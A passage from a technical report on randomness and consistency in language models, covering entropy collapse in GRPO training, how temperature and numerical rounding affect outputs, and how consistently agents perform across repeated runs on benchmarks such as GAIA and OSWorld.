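The formula describes training without intervention. Some of the collapse in such runs comes from clipping, a technical detail of GRPO. The algorithm often uses the same batch of answers for several updates, and clipping is meant to keep these from moving the model too far. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. At the usual setting of 0.2, GRPO stops pushing a rewarded token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing a penalized token's probability down once it has fallen by 20%.

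The upper limit restricts rare tokens but not common ones. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 90% can't rise by 20% because it would pass 100%. The limit therefore blocks rewards for unlikely tokens, which would have raised entropy. The lower limit also acts mostly on rare tokens, because their probabilities can easily change by a fifth. It blocks further penalties on them, which would have lowered entropy.

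*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two limits have these opposite effects in a simplified model of training, provided that one token holds most of the probability, which is usually the case. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct worked on grade-school mathematics, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

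They then trained models with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The upper limit had the stronger effect. When they removed it, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell, more slowly, under real ones. So clipping and rewarding correct answers each cause part of the collapse.

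### Choosing the level of entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether entropy falls only as performance rises, which would make low entropy unavoidable in a capable model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems in many different ways, and the table shows a selection of these runs. Accuracy is the average over 64 answers per question on five mathematics benchmarks, and the last column is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 64.

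| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | At least one right in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO with the usual clipping | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Upper limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Without penalized tokens | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Without rewarded tokens | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
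| Rewarded tokens weighted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

The final entropies differed by a factor of about 60, while accuracy stayed between 42% and 46%. Raising one clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 made the final entropy 30 times as high and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The number of updates per batch also mattered. With one update instead of four, the final entropy was 0.118 nats and accuracy was 44.1%. Less varied training problems also tended to produce lower entropy.

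The high-entropy model did worse on programming problems, which were not part of the training. It was trained with the raised limit and scored 5.9%, while the model with the usual clipping scored 12.4%. Across training, Jin and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between entropy and programming scores, and mostly weak correlations on other tasks.

Cui and colleagues had already designed two ways to slow the collapse, both aimed at the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. One blocks updates from these tokens, and the other penalizes changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their guide for users of a training library, the penalty kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter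 one.

Newer methods set the entropy more directly. Before each update, Li and colleagues compare the model's entropy with a target range. If entropy is below the range, they discard answers with a positive advantage, so that only penalties remain and entropy rises. If it is above the range, they discard answers with a negative advantage. Entropy reaches the target within a few steps, and engineers can schedule the target as they already schedule the size of the updates.

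With this control, average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 53.5%. The difference was clearest in long training runs. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, ordinary GRPO scored 9.9% after 100,000 training samples and 9.4% after 400,000, while the controlled run rose from 13.1% to 16.2%.

Holding entropy at a constant target worked less well. After about 200,000 samples, entropy began to swing widely and performance dropped, because the model made too few mistakes to supply the penalties that keep entropy up. The best schedule let entropy decline slowly and linearly. Some loss of randomness therefore seems to help, as long as it isn't a sudden collapse.

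Xu and colleagues keep all the answers and change their weights. For each token, they estimate whether the update would raise or lower entropy. Let U be the total of the increases and D the total of the decreases. They multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5. The increases grow from 1 to 1.5 and the decreases shrink from 3 to 1.5, so the estimated net change is zero. In tests with two base models on six mathematics benchmarks, this method kept entropy steadier than the methods it was compared with and gave the best final performance.

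All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training was almost entirely on mathematics. They still show that greater capability does not always come with low entropy. Two developers could train equally accurate models from the same base model and end up with very different amounts of randomness.

### Less random is not the same as better calibrated

A model has low entropy when it puts most of its probability on a few outputs, and it is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Reinforcement learning can lower entropy and worsen calibration, even while accuracy rises.

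Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, giving its more likely answer 60% of the time on each. That answer is correct on 60 of the questions, so the model is calibrated. Its average accuracy is 52%, because it answers 60 questions correctly 60% of the time and the other 40 correctly 40% of the time. Now suppose that training makes it always give its more likely answer. Its accuracy rises to 60%, and the entropy of its answers falls from 0.67 nats to zero. But it now gets 40 questions wrong on every run, with complete confidence. Repeated sampling no longer shows any uncertainty, so semantic entropy would miss all 40 errors.

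Cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which pushes base models toward calibration. A reward for right answers has no extra penalty for confident mistakes, and it is highest when the model always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

Jin and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the average log probability per token in right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, right answers generally had higher probabilities. Afterward, the probabilities of both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed, so the model was more confident overall, but its confidence was a weaker indicator of whether an answer was right.

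They also added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized entropy. Compared with ordinary GRPO, penalizing entropy made the model more overconfident and rewarding it made the model less so, with a stronger effect for a larger reward. Across the four runs, the lower the entropy, the greater the overconfidence. Because they set this term themselves, the result is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation across unrelated models would be.

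Their measure is still indirect. Probability per token reflects confidence in the wording as well as in the answer, so a model that consistently uses a standard phrasing will assign higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers. A direct test would sample many answers to each question, before and after the training, and check whether, for example, answers the model gives 80% of the time are right 80% of the time.

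## How much of the variation does temperature control?

Lowering the temperature makes any model's next token less random, but its effect on the answers depends on the model and the task. If one token already has nearly all the probability at every step, temperature hardly matters. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing average scores at different temperatures or by counting how often repeated runs agree. Most studies report only average scores, which can stay the same while individual answers change from run to run.

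### Looser sampling hurts some models far more than others

Yang and colleagues tested five models on the science and mathematics questions of the MMLU exam benchmark, using temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 and top-p values of 0.9 and 1.0. A top-p of 1.0 keeps every token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the drop from the first setting to the loosest one (temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0), as a share of the first score.

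| Model | T 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T 0.6, top-p 1.0 | T 1.0, top-p 0.9 | T 1.0, top-p 1.0 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0 | 53.5 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31% |

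The scores have margins of error of about 2 to 5 points, so the smallest differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. At the usual setting, the two 70-billion-parameter models score almost the same, while at the loosest setting the assistant is 12 points ahead of the base model.

Yang and colleagues write in summary that post-trained models typically lose less than 10%. The 8-billion-parameter assistant loses 20%, slightly more than the large base model, but it loses only 9% when the temperature alone changes and top-p stays at 0.9.

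Size and post-training both appear to affect the loss. Post-training reduced it from 14.5 points to 2.6 in the large model, but only from 17.0 to 12.5 in the small one. This is weak evidence that post-training generally reduces the loss more in large models, because there was only one model for each combination and the two Llama versions differed slightly.

Temperature and top-p also reinforce each other. Keeping every token lowers the small base model's score by half a point and raising the temperature lowers it by 7 points, but doing both lowers it by 17. A higher temperature moves more probability to unlikely tokens, most of which top-p would normally remove.

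Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to the branching factor, because the sampler can change little when a model has few open choices. This fits the four ordinary Llama models, whose relative losses rise with their branching factors. But the reasoning model has the lowest branching factor of the five, yet it loses three times as large a share of its score as the 70-billion-parameter assistant. Its texts are much longer and so involve more random draws, and a smaller model may also recover less often from a bad draw.

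### An average can stay flat while answers change

On some tasks, temperature has no detectable effect on the average score. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked models about obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. A complete answer included both versions. Four open models answered all 1,094 questions at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

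In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) looked at values instead of facts. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and scored models on two scales, from obedient to emancipative and from sacred to secular. Eleven models answered at temperature 0 and at the temperature their developers recommend. No model's score changed significantly on either scale.

These results don't show that individual answers stayed the same. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, each with one right and one wrong option. It gives the right option a probability of 70% on ten of them and 30% on the other ten. Greedy decoding gets the first ten right and the second ten wrong on every run, for a score of 50%. At temperature 1, the model gets an average of 7 + 3 = 10 right, which is still 50%. But two runs give the same answer to a given question only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

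Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. In the example, both numbers are 3 on average, so the test would show no difference even though 6 of the 20 answers had changed.

How researchers choose questions can also produce a drop in accuracy. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) had five models answer factual questions in at most five tokens, ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell for every model. The smaller Llama models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less.

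However, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. In the 20-question example, this rule would keep only the first ten questions. Accuracy would seem to fall from 100% to 70%, even though it is 50% at both temperatures on the full set. The gap between smaller and larger models is more informative than the drop, because the same rule applied to all five models.

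The effect of temperature also depends on the range of temperatures used. Suppose the best token has a probability of 99% at temperature 1, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The best token's probability falls to 87% at temperature 1.2, to 32% at 1.5 and to 3% at 2. Real models don't spread the remaining probability this evenly, but the example shows how accuracy can stay steady up to a temperature of 1 and then collapse.

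For each question, Fastowski and colleagues also recorded the breaking temperature, the lowest at which the model was right less than half the time. Answers with higher entropy at temperature zero tended to break at lower temperatures, but the correlation was only about −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. One reason it wasn't stronger may be that they calculated entropy from the ten most likely tokens, which leaves out the unlikely tokens that high temperatures make more probable.

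Greedy decoding makes a benchmark score easier to repeat but not more precise. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning about this from Miller, who uses true/false questions as an example. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, the variance of a single result is 1/4. At temperature 1, differences between questions contribute 1/12 and the random draws contribute 1/6. Averaging many runs removes the 1/6. Greedy decoding instead turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The whole 1/4 then comes from differences between questions, so repeating the test can't reduce it.

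### Reasoning models and repetition

Temperature has a larger effect when models have to write long, exact answers. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) asked six open models to write simulation code for mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, from a written description. A program checked each result against an expert's version. Each model did 1,000 tasks at each of 12 temperatures between 0 and 1.

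Without reasoning, two Gemma 4 models from Google did about equally well at every temperature, while the other models got worse as it rose. Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, fell the most, from 54% to 42%. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two Gemma models themselves differed in capability, solving 81% and 66% of the tasks at temperature zero. Gerstmayr and colleagues suspect the newer models' design is part of the reason, since Google recommends high temperatures for some uses of them.

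OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned more. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, also found that reasoning protects against randomness. They tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using two prompts for each problem, which gave 78 answers at each temperature.

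| Temperature | Right answers with reasoning | Right answers without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 of 78 | 7 of 78 |
| 0.4 | 44 of 78 | 6 of 78 |
| 0.7 | 43 of 78 | 7 of 78 |
| 1.0 | 43 of 78 | 3 of 78 |

Salah and Muneer emphasize that reasoning improves the score 6-fold at temperature 0 and 14-fold at temperature 1. The larger gain at temperature 1 depends on a fall from seven right answers to three without reasoning. Each problem was run only once per setting, so that fall could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the score stays steady with reasoning, perhaps because a long chain of thought gives the model a chance to correct a bad step.

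Greedy decoding can be worse than sampling for a reasoning model. Salah and Muneer report that DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 model, to prevent endless repetition. The repetition probably comes from the same feedback loop that made GPT-2 repeat a university's name. Greedy decoding stays in the loop as long as the repeated tokens remain the most likely, while a sampler with, say, a 5% chance of leaving on each round leaves after 20 rounds on average.

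Sampling doesn't always prevent loops, though. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3 reasoning models by storing each weight in 2 bits instead of 16, and ran them at temperature 0.6. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92.4% to 17.2%, and it finished its reasoning in only 24% of its responses. Often it had already found an answer but kept rechecking it. They then added a program to detect loops. When it found one, it accepted the model's answer if there was one, and otherwise had the uncompressed model restart the problem. Accuracy rose to 74.2%.

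### Why greedy decoding still gives different texts

Even with greedy decoding, a shared server can return different texts for the same request, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds the total of 1008 to 1010.

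Running a language model involves a vast number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that when the same graphics chip multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit. The chip's parallel cores can finish in an unpredictable order, but the usual software for running language models avoids operations that depend on which core finishes first. These findings show that many engineers were mostly wrong to blame the variation on that order.

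The batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, varies. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, the software may split one sum among several cores to keep them all busy. That changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would produce identical outputs if it were given exactly the same set of requests, but customers cannot control how many other people are using the service at that moment.

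Rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If their logits are 5.000 and 4.999, a difference of 0.002 can put the second token ahead, and greedy decoding will then choose it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8.

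The company then replaced the calculation code with a batch-invariant version, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation.

Eighty texts are still far fewer than sampling produces. Even with a branching factor of 1.02, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 400 million effective versions, so 1,000 sampled responses would nearly all be different. The experiment also counted distinct texts rather than distinct answers. For example, both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City.

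Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two options in each of a set of scenarios, repeating each scenario at least 30 times at temperature zero. The models' consistency across repeats ranged from 91.7% to 100%, with a median of about 99.5%, and six models never changed a choice. The least consistent was Sonar Pro, which Perplexity built to search the web, so different search results may have contributed to its variation.

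A small rate of change can add up in longer tasks. If an agent makes 200 decisions and each has a 0.5% chance of going the other way, all 200 will stay the same only 37% of the time. Test runs of the same agent can therefore differ even at temperature zero.

### The cost of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant code is slower because it can't adapt its calculations to the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses with Qwen3-8B, the ordinary software took 26 seconds and the lab's first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary software.

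LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version of deterministic inference for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. With the two fastest methods, it was still 34% slower on average than normal inference. LMSYS also sent the same prompts 50 times in batches of different sizes. Ordinary software produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs per prompt, while the deterministic version always produced one. LMSYS recommends this version mainly for debugging and for research that others need to reproduce.

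Small numerical differences can do more damage in reinforcement learning. The program that writes a model's practice answers and the program that updates the model often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical results or when the training method corrected for the mismatch.

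Repeatable answers don't require greedy decoding. LMSYS lets users set a seed for each request and then sample at any temperature. Its method adds random noise to the logits and takes the token with the highest total:

token = the i with the largest z_i + T·g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here z_i is a logit and T is the temperature, as in the softmax formula, and u_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. The noise computed from u_i is called Gumbel noise, and it ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

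Suppose the noise values for the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 are 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At temperature 1, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the second token is selected. At temperature 0.5, the same noise is halved, so the totals are 2.05, 1.75 and −0.15, and the first token is selected. At temperature 0, there is no noise, and the rule becomes greedy decoding.

### Sampling, numerics and context

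The formula also helps separate the three sources of variation. Sampling adds the noise term. Numerical differences change the logits slightly, while a change in the prompt, or in anything else the model reads, can change them a great deal.

| Source | What differs between runs | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw | Greedy decoding, or a fixed seed |
| Numerics | The rounding of the logits | Batch-invariant code on the same hardware and software |
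| Prompt or context | The text the model reads | Identical inputs, including search results and tool outputs |

At temperature 1, the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28, more than 600 times a rounding difference of 0.002. Numerical differences add almost nothing to the variation when a model samples at normal temperatures, but they are the only source of it when the model decodes greedily from a fixed input. Even with a fixed seed, outputs may vary if the numerics are not fixed too, because a tiny change in the logits can occasionally change which token is selected.

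Context can matter more than temperature. Didenko and colleagues ranked models by their scores on each value scale and correlated the rankings across different conditions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same.

| What changed | Obedient–emancipative scale | Sacred–secular scale |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| The model's role in the scenario | 0.65 | 0.35 |

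The scores themselves also differed by role. Across all the models, 57% of choices were emancipative or secular when the model acted for a user, compared with 80% when it judged somebody else's behavior. Part of this difference comes from the scenarios, because each role had its own. Didenko and colleagues estimate that even perfectly stable models would have reached correlations of only 0.80 and 0.56 in the last row. The observed correlations are even lower, so the role itself probably had an effect.

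Some prompt changes matter less. Gerstmayr and colleagues wrote six versions of the instructions for one step of their task and four for another, and success rates changed only moderately. Their rewrites kept the task the same, whereas a new role changes what the model has to decide.

In an agent, the three sources affect each other. A random draw or a near-tie can lead the agent to run a different command, which returns a different result that becomes part of the context for every later step. Experimenters can measure each source separately by holding the other two fixed. For example, they could run an agent greedily with batch-invariant code and recorded tool outputs, check that every run is identical, and then turn on sampling alone.

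This is possible with open models but not with most commercial ones, because customers don't control the batches and often can't set the temperature. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for the models they reached through company services, including Claude Opus 4.8. But according to OpenRouter, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 had already dropped the temperature setting, so the zero may have had no effect on Opus 4.8. All the controlled temperature comparisons above used open models or older commercial ones. For the newest commercial models, outside researchers can usually measure only the combined variation from sampling and numerics, at the developer's chosen settings.

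## Do more capable models behave more consistently from run to run?

An agent's average score doesn't show how consistent it is. Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of their runs. One always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

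Researchers use three measures to tell such agents apart. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, then for that task:

- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is p^k
- outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time

A benchmark score is the average over all its tasks. For the two agents, the scores are:

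| Agent | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Has a 70% chance on every task | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

An agent that fails at random is nearly perfect for a user who can try five times and recognize a good result, but nearly useless for one who needs five successes in a row.

Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether the agent succeeds, so an agent that fails every task on every run scores 1. Pass^k depends on accuracy as well as consistency, so an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of only 0.77.

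Testers don't know p, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Their estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k of those runs that contain only successes. Suppose five of six runs succeeded and k is 4. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and 5 of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^4 is 1/3.

### Why a better model can vary more

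If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance in its success is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it falls as the variance rises.

| Chance of success | Variance | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
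| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A model that gradually gets better at a task moves down this table, from failing reliably, to succeeding about half the time, to succeeding reliably. Until it succeeds about half the time, every improvement makes it less consistent, even if nothing has gone wrong inside the model.

The effect on a whole benchmark depends on its mix of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has an easy, a medium and a hard task, and a weak model solves them 95%, 50% and 5% of the time. Its outcome consistency is 0.54. A stronger model that solves them 99%, 95% and 50% of the time scores 0.59, which is hardly better, because its results on the hard task are as unpredictable as the weak model's were on the medium one. If the testers then replace the easy task with a very hard one that the stronger model solves 5%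 of the time, the model's score drops back to 0.54. Testers often replace easy benchmarks with harder ones, so models can keep improving for years without becoming more consistent on the current tests.

A fair comparison of consistency between models has to take success rates into account, because a model that is less consistent than its predecessor may be more erratic, or it may now sometimes solve tasks that the older model always failed.

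### Fifteen agents, five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

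The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that differences between runs would come from other sources, such as rounding. Reasoning models, which don't offer this setting, ran at the companies' defaults and probably sampled their tokens, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness (whether it copes with technical faults and rephrased requests). The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website by the same researchers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

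The overall score is a poor measure of variation between runs, though, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. Robustness makes up a third, and had little room to rise because every agent already scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness.

An early preprint of the paper used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, which gave a task zero whenever its five runs disagreed. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task with four successes and one failure. It is still slightly generous because five runs can't split evenly. A task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

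The table groups the corrected scores from the Princeton website by agent accuracy. The last two columns show how similar the agents' actions were from run to run.

| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Same types of action | Same order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.63–0.78 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.77 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.65–0.76 |
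| 28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.71–0.75 |
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The four most accurate agents are the most consistent, followed closely by the least accurate agent. The agents in between are less consistent. The p(1 − p) argument roughly predicts this pattern, since very weak agents mostly fail and very strong ones mostly succeed.

A score of 0.85 still leaves plenty of variation. If half of the tasks with mixed results split 4 to 1 and the other half 3 to 2, a mixed task scores 0.20 on average. An overall score of 0.85 then implies that about 19% of tasks had mixed results, and the lowest score in the table, 0.55, would imply 56%.

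The same numbers can be used to check whether the best agents are consistent only because they are accurate. An agent with average accuracy a varies most between runs when its chance of success is a on every task, which gives a variance of a(1 − a). For the agent with 80% accuracy, this maximum is 0.16. Its outcome consistency is 0.85, so its actual variance is (1 − 0.85) / 4, or 0.0375, which is 23% of the maximum. This share is between 20% and 29% for the four most accurate agents and between 27% and 45% for the other eleven.

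By this measure, the best agents behave more consistently than their accuracy alone requires. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers just 15 agents. The website's scores are also probably averages over both benchmarks. If so, an agent that did much better on one than on the other would also have a lower share.

### Do larger models have more ways to go wrong?

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, although larger models do better on most of the other measures. Their explanation is that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so it takes different paths on different runs, while a model that can solve it in only one way does the same thing every time.

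This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it against the simpler explanation that smaller models fail more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues themselves suggest that low accuracy on GAIA's harder tasks explains why some models were more consistent on those tasks than on the easier ones.

Across GAIA's three levels of difficulty, most models' consistency rose or fell steadily from easy to hard rather than dipping on the middle level. The p(1 − p) argument can explain this too. A strong model might go from a 95% chance of success on easy tasks to 60% on hard ones and become less consistent, while a weak model might go from 40% to 5% and become more consistent. A model's consistency would dip in the middle only if its chance of success passed through one half there.

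The last two columns of the table do not show that more capable models vary their actions more from run to run, as we would expect if knowing more methods made them inconsistent. The least accurate agent had the lowest consistency scores for both the types and the order of its actions. This evidence is only indirect, because accuracy is not the same as size. A better test would take tasks that a small and a large model solve equally often and count the different methods each model uses in its successful runs.

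Rabanser and colleagues compared the types of action in different runs by measuring how often each type, such as a web search or a file edit, occurred in each run. They compared order by counting how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another. Suppose an agent searches, reads, calculates and answers on one run, and reads, searches, calculates and answers on the next. Each type occurs equally often in both runs, so the score for types is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires replacing two of the four actions, so the score for order is 0.5.

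All 15 agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues take this to mean that agents choose similar actions but vary in when they take them, and call for more stable planning. But the score for order can't be higher than the score for types, because a difference in the types of action also counts as a difference in order, so the existence of a gap isn't evidence about the agents. The size of the gap, usually 0.1 or a little more, does suggest that agents often take the same steps in a different order.

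This kind of variation can be harmless. An agent may reach the same decision whether it reads a customer's booking or the refund policy first. The variation matters more to people who have to audit the agent's work or predict its cost. Even among successful runs of the same task, the standard deviation of the resources used, such as time and money, was roughly 20% to 40% of the average.

Rabanser and colleagues also defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to that on realistic tasks, and they expect new benchmarks to stay hard as models improve. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

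### Why computer-use agents fail on a second try

Computer-use agents operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran such agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in office software, web browsers and operating systems. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results varied from run to run on about 42% of the tasks.

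They also ran six agents three times on each task, with these results:

| Agent's model | One run succeeds | All three succeed | Two more successes after a first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 45% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 51% | 36% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 23% | 13% | 55% |

The last column divides the second number by the first, which gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed twice more. This chance rises with accuracy through the whole table, so more capable agents are better at repeating a success, at least on this benchmark. Their results don't necessarily vary less overall, because the weak agents fail many tasks on every run.

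Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find the causes of the variation. To remove randomness in the model, they ran the three small models at the bottom of the table with greedy decoding and batch-invariant code. The share of tasks with three successes rose from 13% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS, but it fell from 22% to 17% for Qwen.

Even with greedy decoding, the runs differed. Qwen succeeded in 29% of its runs but solved only 17% of tasks all three times. These two numbers would be the same if the model were fully deterministic and the computer behaved identically in every run. The differences probably came from the computer, since a window that loads a moment later changes the screenshot the model receives. Adding a fixed plan to greedy decoding returned Qwen to its original level, changed little for OpenCUA, and removed most of UI-TARS's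 gain.

The three stronger models were tested with changes to the appearance of the screen, the instructions or the plan. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Retries without specific feedback | 56% | 67% | 50% |
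| Retries with specific feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65% | 66% | 42% |

An agent's results can vary because it interprets vague instructions differently on each run. Suppose the user asks for a larger heading and the grading program accepts only 24 points. An agent that picks a different sensible size each time will pass only when it picks 24. A person might have been satisfied with every run, so some of the measured inconsistency comes from the grading.

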